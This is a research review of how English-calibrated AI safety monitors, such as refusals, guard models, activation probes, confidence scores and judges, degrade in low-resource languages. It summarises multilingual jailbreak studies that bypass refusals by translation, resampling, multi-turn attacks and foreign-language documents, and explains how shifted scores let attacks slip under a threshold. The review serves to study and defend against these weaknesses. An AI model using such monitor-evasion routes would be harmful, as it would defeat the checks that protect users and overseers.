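# Safety monitors calibrated in English and their reliability in low-resource languages

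## How a monitor is calibrated, and what can change with the language

A safety monitor automatically checks a language model and flags or blocks harmful requests, harmful outputs or unreliable answers. Developers usually put several monitors around one model and train and tune most of them on English data, but people write to the models in a hundred or more languages. A monitor that catches most harmful requests in English may miss many of them in Amharic, or flag harmless messages in Tamil, and an operator with only English test results cannot tell. The concern is greatest for low-resource languages, which have little text in training data.

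Research has also focused mostly on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main language technology conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. English appeared about ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language, and half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. Of 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described safety training and attack testing in more than one language.

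### Five kinds of monitor

Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and this trained refusal is a monitor. It reads the conversation and outputs text, either a refusal or an answer. The model's weights set the boundary between the two, so an operator cannot simply make the model refuse more readily in one language. Researchers measure refusal by sending the model a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones and counting the refusals in each; a refusal of a harmless request is a false refusal. Current training does not make refusal robust against determined attackers, so Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, turn to further checks that run while the model is in use.

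A guard model is a separate classifier, often a small language model, that reads a prompt, a response or both as text and labels them safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are well-known examples. The guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checks prompts only. There is usually a numerical score behind the label. The guard generates a verdict word, and the probability of that word can serve as the score, as in the tests in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026).

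Confidence scores concern a different risk, that the model's answer is wrong. Some methods compute the score from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, or from the agreement between several answers to one question. Others ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Software often acts on the resulting number, between 0 and 1, without human review. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a router passes a request to a more capable system when confidence is below a threshold, and a guardrail blocks a request when the probability of harm is above a threshold.

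A probe does not read text at all. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are the activations. A linear probe multiplies them by learned weights, averages the result over the prompt and converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

score = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b )

Here xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, n is the number of tokens, w and b are the values the probe learned in training, and σ is the logistic function. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. In tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, the best probes from Kramár and colleagues did about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put such probes into Gemini.

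The last kind of monitor is the judge model, a general language model with written grading instructions. It reads a request and a response and outputs a verdict or a grade. For instance, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, used a judge to grade the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 3. Judges also supply the labels researchers use to evaluate other monitors. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, used GPT-4o-mini to count refusals in 23 languages. It agreed with people on 92.5% of 600 audited examples, and it more often mislabeled a non-refusal as a refusal than the reverse. A judge that is weaker in some language will distort every figure it helps produce for that language, including those for guards and refusals.

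These kinds of monitor overlap. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a probe to predict whether an answer is correct, so its output is also a confidence score. Developers also combine monitors in sequence. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built, a request with a low probe score passes, a request with a high score counts as an attack, and a language model checks only those in between, about 8% of cases. The cascade therefore has two thresholds. In a language where probe scores run low, more attacks would fall below the lower threshold and pass without the language model checking them.

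### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most monitors produce a score, or an operator can derive one, for example by asking a yes-or-no judge the same question five times and averaging the answers. The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. (For confidence scores the direction is reversed, because a low value is the warning.) The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Papers on guard models, such as *BabelSafe* (2026), call these recall and false positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. A monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, but its false alarm rate is also 100%.

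To set a threshold, an engineer can start from the harmless side. The engineer collects the scores of harmless cases, decides what share α of false alarms is tolerable, and puts the threshold at the matching point in the sorted list:

τ(α) = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of harmless cases

With 1,000 harmless prompts and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is roughly the 950th-lowest score. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026), a paper on hidden statistical marks in machine-written text, uses this rule to set a separate threshold for each language and also one global threshold from the pooled text of all languages. The paper uses the global threshold to model what a deployed system does.

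Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms. Du and colleagues use the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers are 95% correct in English. With any of these methods, engineers should choose the threshold on one set of data and report error rates on another, because using the same data for both can make the monitor look better than it is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports that one of its measures dropped by about 0.12 on average when the threshold was chosen on held-out data.

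A threshold's guarantee holds only for cases like those used to calibrate it. If those cases are pooled from several languages, the guarantee holds for the average over the pool, not necessarily for each language. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) used one threshold for news in 16 African languages. The threshold met its 90% target overall but reached only 77.5% in Somali.

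Unlike detection and false alarm rates, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUROC measures only this ranking, known as discrimination, adding 10 to every score does not change it.

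Calibration is about whether a score means what it says. A calibrated threshold delivers the error rates that the engineer expected of it; a calibrated confidence of 70% belongs to answers that are right 70% of the time. The usual measure for confidence is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence (Kyriakou and colleagues use 10 bins, Du and colleagues 15), takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

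ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |share right in b − average confidence in b|

For example, 100 answers might be split into two bins. The first bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9, and 80% of them are right. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.6, and 55% of them are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A monitor can be well calibrated but useless at ranking answers, or the reverse. Kyriakou and colleagues included a baseline that guesses at random, calling answers right as often as they were right in the training data. On one set of questions its ECE was 0.04, which looks excellent, but its AUROC was 0.50, which means it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Their probe, trained and tested in French, had a worse ECE of 0.12 but an AUROC of 0.82. Good ranking with poorly calibrated scores is the more hopeful combination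 because it is easy to fix.

### Three ways to fail in another language

Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless prompts and for harmful prompts each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In English, the harmless prompts average 0 and the harmful ones average 2. The engineer wants 5% false alarms and sets the threshold at 1.645, because 5% of a standard normal distribution lies above that point. The threshold is 0.355 below the harmful average, so 64% of harmful prompts score above it. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between the two scores has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

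The monitor then goes into service in a second language, with the English threshold.

| | Harmless average | Harmful average | AUROC | False alarms at 1.645 | Detection at 1.645 | Detection after resetting to 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 5% | 64% | 64% |
| Shifted scores | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 33% | 64% |
| Weaker separation | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 5% | 26% | 26% |
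| Changed base rate | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 5% | 64% | 64% |

In Case A, *shifted scores*, both averages fall by 0.8, and detection drops from 64% to 33%. The ranking is unchanged, so a new threshold of 0.845 restores the English error rates exactly. If both averages instead rose by 0.8, detection would climb to 88%, but the monitor would flag 20% of harmless prompts, and speakers of that language would have many ordinary messages blocked. Aziz and colleagues report a similar downward shift inside three open models.

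In case B, *weaker separation*, the harmful average falls to 1.0 and the harmless average stays the same. Detection at the English threshold is 26%, close enough to the 33% of case A that an operator who looked only at that figure might think the two cases were the same problem. But AUROC is now 0.76. To detect 64% of harmful prompts again, the engineer would have to lower the threshold to 0.645 and accept 26% false alarms. No threshold restores the monitor's English performance, so the monitor itself has to be improved, for example with more training data in the language or a different underlying model.

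Case C is the *changed base rate*. The scores behave as they do in English, but the proportion of harmful prompts is different. Suppose 10% of prompts in the English data are harmful. Out of 1,000 prompts, the monitor flags 64 of the 100 harmful ones and 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so 59% of its alarms are correct. In a language where 1% of prompts are harmful, it flags about 6 of 10 harmful prompts and 50 of 990 harmless ones, so only 11% of its alarms are correct. A reviewer who learned to trust the alarms in English would trust them far too much here. The engineer can raise the threshold to about 3.1 to bring the share of correct alarms back to 59%, but the monitor then detects only 14% of the harmful prompts.

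A confidence score is used to catch wrong answers rather than harmful prompts, and the base rate of wrong answers nearly always changes with the language, because models know less in some languages than in others. Kyriakou and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 38% of a set of factual questions correctly in English and 14% in Japanese. Even if right and wrong answers each had the same distribution of scores in both languages, by Bayes' rule the odds that an answer with a given score is right would be multiplied by (0.14/0.86) / (0.38/0.62), or 0.27, in Japanese. A score that meant a 70% chance of being right in English, or odds of 7 to 3, would mean a 38% chance in Japanese. Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct for this with simple arithmetic, but finding that rate requires labelled cases in the language.

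Shifted scores are also easier to notice than weaker separation, because they change how often the monitor raises alarms on ordinary harmless traffic. Weaker separation, in the form given here, does not affect that rate. An engineer who recomputes the threshold from harmless prompts in the new language will get 1.645 again and conclude that nothing is wrong. Detecting the loss requires harmful examples in that language, which are harder to find.

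A change of language can weaken separation and shift the base rate at the same time. In the models Du and colleagues tested, the AUROC of confidence falls from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil, so confidence is worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy also falls, which changes the base rate of errors. A new threshold may therefore fix only part of the failure.

### Resource tiers

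Nobody tests a monitor in all of the world's about 7,000 languages. Researchers sort languages into resource tiers by how much text in each probably went into a model's training. Developers seldom publish those amounts, so researchers usually estimate them from a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many training sets derive. Aziz and colleagues call a language high-resource above 1% of the archive, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Their high tier includes English, German, Chinese and Japanese. The medium tier contains Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian, and the low tier consists of Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Yoo and colleagues use the same cutoffs.

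*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports that English accounts for 41% of pages, German 6%, Thai 0.37%, Tamil 0.049% and Fijian 0.0001%. Across the paper's languages, machine translation quality correlates at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of pages.

Still, the tiers are a rough proxy, and studies disagree on where Hindi belongs. Aziz and colleagues class it as medium-resource. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) classes it as high-resource, under an older scheme based on both labelled and unlabelled data. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) classes it as low-resource, because 0.04% of websites are in Hindi. *BYOL* (2026) instead counts words in a cleaned web corpus and defines low-resource languages as those with between 5 million and 2 billion words. Two studies that report a result for "low-resource languages" may therefore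 have few languages in common.

The archive is also a poor measure of some languages. Burkert and colleagues warn that the software that identifies a page's language probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) reports that the archive's statistics covered just 160 languages, which leaves thousands of others with no recorded share.

Page counts omit other factors that affect how well resourced a language is. Burkert and colleagues put Korean and Arabic in their top tier, although both have a smaller share of pages than Czech, because the leading laboratories invest in them specifically. They put Tagalog in the bottom tier despite its 80 million speakers, because the Philippine web is largely in English. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found no agreed meaning of "low-resource". Researchers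 referred to data, but also to money, politics, the availability of speakers and experts, and a community's say in what gets built.

The most serious limitation of a tier, for anyone checking a monitor, is that it describes the web and not the particular model. Du and colleagues tested 25 models in Tamil. The eight built on one Qwen base lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy compared with English, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7, even though Tamil's share of Common Crawl was the same for all of them. A tier can suggest which languages to check first, but it can't replace a measurement.

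### Tokenizer fertility

Before a model or a text-reading monitor processes a message, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Common English words are mostly single tokens, because the tokenizer's vocabulary comes from text in which they were frequent. Words in a rarer language break into several pieces, in the worst case into single bytes. Tokenizer fertility is the average number of tokens per word. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, defines it, together with a premium over English, as

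fertility = tokens / words

premium = fertility in the language / fertility in English

English comes out near 1.2 on the six tokenizers in *Beyond Fertility* (2025). On GPT-5's tokenizer, Somide found a median premium of 1.88 across African languages, with 7.4 for Amharic and 8.9 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. On the same tokenizer, Indian languages need from 1.57 times (Hindi) to 13.7 times (Santali) as many tokens as English, according to *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026).

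These comparisons use translations of the same sentences, which is necessary because what counts as a word varies with the writing system. For Thai or Chinese, some studies count characters instead of words. Gubler (2026) does this in *Tokka-Bench*, which is why the fertility reported for Thai on one tokenizer is 0.37, and advises against comparing fertility figures across scripts.

High fertility makes a monitor slower and more expensive to run, and less text fits into its input. A fixed input length holds about 11% as much text in N'Ko as in English. Fertility can also change the monitor's scores. If a confidence score multiplies the probabilities of all tokens in an answer, and each token has a probability of 0.95, an English answer of 12 tokens scores 0.54. The same answer scores 0.38 in Hindi, where it takes 19 tokens, and 0.01 in Amharic, where it takes 89. The real drop is smaller,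 because the later pieces of a word are easier to predict than the first, and averaging over tokens removes much of it. But a developer who set the threshold in English would still get shifted scores in the other two languages, even if the model answered equally well in all three.

Fertility depends partly on engineering. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes an attempt to lower it for Nepali by adding Nepali text to the tokenizer's training data. Fertility did not change, because the limit came from the pre-tokenizer, an earlier step that roughly splits text into words. One widely copied rule for that step does not count the vowel signs of Indian scripts as letters, so it splits words at them.

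It is hard to say how much of a monitor's trouble comes from fertility, because languages with little training text also tend to have high fertility. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five school subjects and found that accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 comparisons, but the paper says training data probably accounts for part of this. Yoo and colleagues controlled for fertility when they compared a model's internal activations across 31 languages, and the differences between resource tiers remained.

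## Whether models still refuse harmful requests in other languages

In 2023, GPT-4 often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages that it refused in English. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* put a standard set of harmful requests through Google Translate, and 79% of them got past the model's refusals in at least one low-resource language. The rate was under 1% in English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), and below 15% in high-resource languages, according to a systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Other groups soon confirmed the pattern. Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, and found that low-resource languages drew harmful answers about three times as often as high-resource ones. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four models on a larger set,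 XSafety, and found all four less safe outside English. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found both more harmful and more irrelevant answers in low-resource languages. GPT-4 followed about 80% of instructions in those languages, compared with almost 100% in high-resource ones.

The measurements published in 2026 no longer agree. On MultiJail's prompts, most of the newest models give unsafe answers about as often in high-resource languages as in low-resource ones, and some are least safe in English. But in a test of 78 low-resource languages, even the best of ten models gave unsafe answers to more than a fifth of the requests it had handled safely in English.

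### The MultiJail rerun

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), from the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, sent MultiJail's prompts to 13 models. They collected 81,900 responses, or two per model for each prompt in each language. In the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), 24.5% of responses were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese).

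Most of that small gap comes from three models. Llama 3.1-8B was 17.4 points less safe in the low-resource languages, EXAONE 3.5-7.8B, a small model from the Korean company LG, was 9.4 points less safe, and Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points less safe. Without those three the average gap would be slightly below zero. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, o4-mini, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 were all marginally safer in the low-resource languages, by 0.1 to 1.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no difference worth mentioning. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points less safe. (The paper's text puts every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within 1 point, which its own figure for Gemini contradicts.)

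Lee and colleagues report that the overall gap of 2.3 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Each group has more than 24,000 responses, so a test that treated every response as independent would give a far smaller p-value. Their test presumably used some coarser grouping. The models differ so much that the individual figures matter more than the average. Llama 3.1-8B has a serious problem in Swahili and Javanese, while GPT-5.2 shows no measurable problem with these prompts.

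### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A model's unsafe rate in Bengali can reflect several causes at once. The model may have had weak safety training, the prompt may be hard to refuse in any language, the model may process Bengali badly, or a particular prompt may have been translated badly. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues try to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. They treat 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models as the pupils and MultiJail's prompts, in all ten languages, as the questions. They generated ten responses per prompt, about 1.9 million in all, and had GPT-5.2 grade them.

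The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

P(safe) = σ( αᵢ · [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, as in the formula for a probe. The first bracket is ability and the second is difficulty:

- θⱼ is the model's general tendency to respond safely.
- δⱼL is how much that tendency changes for this model in this language.
- βᵢ is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
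- γL is how much harder the language makes every prompt, for all models.
- τᵢL is the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language, after the other terms have done their work.
- αᵢ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

δ, γ and τ are zero for English, so the other languages are measured against it. In an invented example, α is 1, θ is 2 and β is −1. In English the bracket is then 3, and the model responds safely 95% of the time. In Swahili, with δ at −0.5 and γ at 0.3, the bracket falls to 2.2 and the safe rate to 90%. If this prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in Swahili, the safe rate falls further, to 67%. More safety training in Swahili would address the first drop, but the second calls for checking the prompt and its translation.

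The responses alone cannot determine all these values. Someone could add 0.5 to γ for Swahili, subtract 0.5 from every τ in Swahili, and get exactly the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore hold τ close to zero for the 40 prompts that behave most alike across languages, and use a statistical prior that pulls most of the other τ values towards zero. This means the estimates of τ depend on an assumption that prompt-specific trouble is rare. The fitted model does predict well, with an AUROC of 0.875 for a language excluded from the fitting.

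On MultiJail, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. A configuration is a model with a particular sampling setting, and most models appear with four settings, so the 22 represent perhaps seven models. They are all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek ones and 2 of the 5 Claude ones. Grok had by far the largest gap between languages, giving unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. With reasoning switched off, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was only about 3%. GPT models mostly followed the older pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese. On XSafety, which has different prompts and six new languages, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, including 8 GPT configurations that had not been least safe in English on MultiJail.

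Grok was 6 to 9 points less safe in English than in each of the low-resource languages, including Bengali, even after Zhang and colleagues corrected for responses that were safe only because Grok hadn't understood the request. They had a second model sort Grok's safe responses into real refusals and failures to understand, and 2.2% were failures. They also read 300 pairs of responses themselves. Typically, the English response complied in detail and the low-resource one was a short refusal.

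Low-resource languages did differ from English in consistency. With ten responses to each prompt, one can compute the entropy of a model's behaviour,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of the ten responses that are safe. Entropy is 0 when the model always does the same thing and 1 when it refuses half the time. It was lowest in English and higher in low-resource languages, where more prompts sat near the boundary between refusal and compliance. That matters to anyone who is allowed more than one try. Suppose that in English a model always answers 5% of harmful prompts and always refuses the rest, while in another language it refuses half of them always and answers the other half one time in ten. A test with one response per prompt finds 5% unsafe in both languages. A user who sends each prompt ten times gets an answer to 5% of them in English and to about 33% in the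 other language, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ is 0.65 and that applies to half the prompts. Most benchmarks report something close to the single-try figure.

### Seventy-eight low-resource languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports the least reassuring result. It tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages, counting only requests that a model handled safely in English. After translation, an average of 21.9% of these requests produced an unsafe response from the best model, and 44.4% from the worst. The risk was concentrated in some language families, which were largely the same for every model.

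Migone also reports two weaknesses. The ranking of language families is hard to separate from translation quality, because the families with the most unsafe responses are also those where translation tends to break down. Differences between models in that pattern remained after every control. The ranking of the models is also a poor basis for choosing one to buy, because nine of the ten changed places across three ways of applying the "safe in English" condition, even though the responses were the same.

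Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data (2026), which sells language data. The company has its own page for a study of 79 languages with almost the same title, *Global Security Blind Spots*, and a press release from Welo Data (2025) names David Harper, one of its data scientists, as the lead author. Welo Data stands to gain from evidence that developers need more multilingual data. That isn't a reason to dismiss the result, since most researchers in this field work for companies with something to sell, but a replication by an unconnected group would be useful.

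### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement is arithmetic. Lee and colleagues compare two overall rates, and Migone counts movement in one direction only. Let e be the share of prompts with an unsafe response in English, l the share in the other language, and b the share in both. Migone's rate is then

bypass rate = (l − b) / (1 − e)

In the MultiJail rerun, the average failure rates were 22.2% in English (e) and 24.5% in the other languages (l). If every prompt that fails in English also fails in the other language, b is 22.2% and the bypass rate is 3%. If no prompt fails in both, b is zero and the bypass rate is 31%. If failures in the two languages are unrelated, the bypass rate is 24.5%, which is within Migone's range. A model with a gap of 2.3 points between languages could therefore have a bypass rate of about 25%.

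Chance alone also produces bypasses. A model that gives an unsafe response one time in ten, at random, in every language has no language gap, but its bypass rate is 10%. Zhang and colleagues found that responses vary more in low-resource languages than in English, so this effect is probably not small. A bypass rate also omits cases where a model complies in English but refuses in the other language. Lee and colleagues found 1,048 cases where translation into Korean changed a model's behaviour. Of these, 711 went from compliance in English to refusal in Korean, and 336 went the other way.

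This arithmetic cannot fully explain the 44.4% figure for Migone's worst model, which is well above the 31% ceiling in the example. That model's unsafe rate in those 78 languages must be much higher than the rerun's average for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

Studies also differ in what they count as safe. A model that misreads a request and replies with something irrelevant has done no harm, but it has not refused either, and it may well comply once a later version understands the language. *MSTS* (2025), a test of models that read images as well as text, has a separate category for this, "safe by accident". For MiniCPM-2.6, a small open model, 5.0% of responses in English were safe by accident, and 47.8% across ten other languages. The unsafe rates were 3.0% and 7.5%. If one leaves out the accidents, the unsafe share of what remains is 3.2% in English and 14.4% elsewhere, so the gap grows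 from 4.5 points to about 11. (Much of it comes from Hindi, where the model began its responses with "yes" unusually often and 36.5% were unsafe.)

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), native speakers scored six models' responses to 400 harmful prompts in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most of the models understood Yoruba poorly, which made attacks look less successful than they would be against a model that understood the language. In Nigerian Pidgin, which is closer to English, up to half of the responses that engaged with the request were harmful, compared with up to 63% in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes similar behaviour in small open models, which switched language mid-response or rephrased the request instead of answering it, most of all in Twi and Hausa. One of them, AfriqueQwen, complied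 with harmful requests most openly in English. Incomprehension is often the right explanation for small models' behaviour in Yoruba or Twi, although Zhang and colleagues could rule it out as the main explanation for Grok's.

Which models a study includes probably matters most. The clearest evidence is in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which tested eight open models on translations of the same harmful prompts. These are the shares of scored responses that were unsafe, for four of the models:

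| Language | Llama-70B | Olmo-32B | Apertus-70B | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.9% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Chinese | 12.2% | 7.5% | 15.5% | 0.4% |
| Czech | 1.7% | 11.3% | 16.3% | 0.3% |
| Estonian | 0.8% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| Albanian | 5.1% | 17.6% | 19.5% | 0.6% |
| Bengali | 6.8% | 15.6% | 10.8% | 0.4% |
| Amharic | 5.0% | 3.9% | 9.0% | 0.9% |

Llama was much safer in Estonian than in English, while Olmo and Apertus were much less safe. OpenAI's gpt-oss barely changed. All four models received the same translations, so translation errors cannot explain why safety rose in one model and fell in two others. The Amharic row is the least reliable because Apertus got stuck repeating text on most Amharic prompts, and the 9.0% is based on the few remaining responses.

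Small open models generally show the largest increase in unsafe responses outside English. Llama 3.2-1B gave unsafe responses to 6 of 313 harmful prompts in English and 179 in Bengali, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026). *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that Llama 3.1-8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 prompts in English, but gave 35 to 375 prompts across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. *RedVox* (2026) tested speech models and found that unsafe responses rose from 5.1% in English to 10.0% in other languages, with most of the rise coming from open models. The proprietary models stayed at or below 3.1% overall, while Voxtral, an open model, reached 28% in Spanish and French.

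Resource tiers also predict refusal poorly for languages other than Spanish and French, which are not low-resource. Llama 3.2-1B gave unsafe responses to 48% of the prompts in Japanese, 22% in Thai and 10% in Vietnamese, although Japanese has far more text on the web than Thai. A developer who checked only the lowest tier would have missed the language with the second-highest rate of unsafe responses among that model's eight.

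MultiJail's choice of languages is another possible explanation. Its low-resource group has only three languages, each with tens of millions of speakers, so a commercial laboratory has good reason to cover them. Migone's 78 languages include many that a laboratory might not cover, and the concentration of unsafe responses in certain language families fits this explanation. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) provides some evidence against it. The study tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Single translated requests were ineffective there as well, and the attackers had to use conversations of several turns. However, four more languages is still far fewer than 78, and isiXhosa and isiZulu also have millions of speakers.

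Faulty translation is harder to assess because it can make a model look either safer or less safe. It can garble a request until it is no longer harmful, or remove the words that would have triggered a refusal while leaving enough of the request for the model to answer. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that machine translation tends to be worse for languages with less text, so any distortion is largest in the languages of interest. The effect seems limited on MultiJail, where translation quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in τ, although Zhang and colleagues traced some of the most extreme values to severe mistranslations. XSafety was translated more carefully. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), professionals proofread the machine translations twice, and over 99% of a random sample passed inspection. Many configurations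 were least safe in English on XSafety too, so bad translation is an unlikely cause of that finding. Migone's paper acknowledges that bad translation could have affected its results across 78 languages.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave models harmful requests in English together with a web page, either in English or translated into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. In closed models, refusals fell from 49.1% of scored answers with English pages to 43.2% with translated ones. In small open models, they fell from 21.6% to 14.1%, but in models of around 30 billion parameters they rose slightly. Foreign-language text can therefore weaken refusal even when the request is in English, though the effect is modest and depends on the model. For any product that reads web pages or documents, a test made up only of translated prompts will miss part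 of the risk.

The last possible explanation is the age of the benchmark. MultiJail has been public since 2023, and a laboratory could have trained on its prompts, deliberately or by scraping the web. Researchers do train on such sets. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, for example, takes all its multilingual training prompts from XSafety. A model that had learned to refuse MultiJail's 315 prompts in Swahili might still answer new ones. Lee and colleagues found that four of the five large open models they tested were as safe in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones on MultiJail, but all five complied more often in Korean than in English on a new set of short harmful requests that they prepared. The languages and the grading differ between the two tests, so this is only a hint. To settle the question, someone would have to write new prompts in Swahili, Bengali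 and Javanese and compare the refusal rates with those on the old ones.

Differences in the models and the measure are the best supported of these explanations. The choice of languages probably accounts for some of the remaining variation, and nobody yet knows how much training on old benchmarks has contributed. For developers, this means a published figure for one model, even a recent one, is a poor guide to another.

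### Korean, and the wording of the request

The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* uses Korean, which has much less text on the web than English but is not a low-resource language. Lee and colleagues wrote or adapted 1,235 harmful tasks on subjects such as weapons, terrorism, fraud and military secrets. Most of the prompts disguise the request with jailbreak techniques like role-play, invented credentials or scrambled text. Professional translators produced Korean versions. For about half the tasks, they also made versions set in Korea, replacing American institutions and places with Korean ones, to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the setting.

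A refusal scores 0. Any other response is checked against up to seven yes-or-no questions about the help it gives, each weighted from 1 to 3 for severity. Its score is the weighted share of questions answered yes, from 0 to 100. Panels of judge models graded the responses, and they agreed less with human graders in Korean than in English.

Models gave less harmful responses in Korean than in English. On tasks with no particular national setting, the average harmfulness score was about 10 points lower in Korean, and it fell for 12 of the 14 models, all but Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Pro. Changing the setting from the United States to Korea lowered the score by about another 4 points. Mistral Large 3 had the largest drop, 28 points, although it was also one of the models that did clearly worse in low-resource languages on MultiJail.

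Lee and colleagues then removed the jailbreak wording, cut each request down to one or two plain sentences, and measured how often the models complied. Compliance averaged only 9.6%, and the advantage of Korean shrank to 0.9 points. The earlier 10-point gap was in a weighted harm score, not a compliance rate, so the fall from 10 to 0.9 somewhat exaggerates the change. The 0.9-point average also combines opposite results: the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still complied less in Korean, by 4.5 points, while the five large open models complied more, by 6.0 points, as the work from 2023 would have predicted.

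The likely reason is that jailbreak writers refined the prompts in English against American models until they worked, and translation then spoiled some of the tricks. Much of the 10-point drop therefore comes from translation weakening the attacks, at least for the open models, so it is poor evidence about attackers who write their prompts in Korean from the start. Lee and colleagues point to CAGE, another Korean benchmark, where prompts adapted to Korean culture succeeded more often than direct translations.

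Test sets built by translating English jailbreaks can make a model look safer in the new language than it is, because translation can stop a jailbreak from working. Plain requests are less affected because they contain less that translation can disrupt.

### False refusals

MultiJail contains only harmful prompts, so it cannot show whether a model has become better at recognising harm or just refuses more. Lee and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to each of their tasks, on the same topic and with similar keywords. Their refusal rates, as classified by Gemini 3.1 Pro, were:

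| Version | Harmful, closed models | Harmful, open models | Harmless, closed models | Harmless, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 23.2% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Korean | 65.9% | 26.5% | 11.3% | 5.9% |
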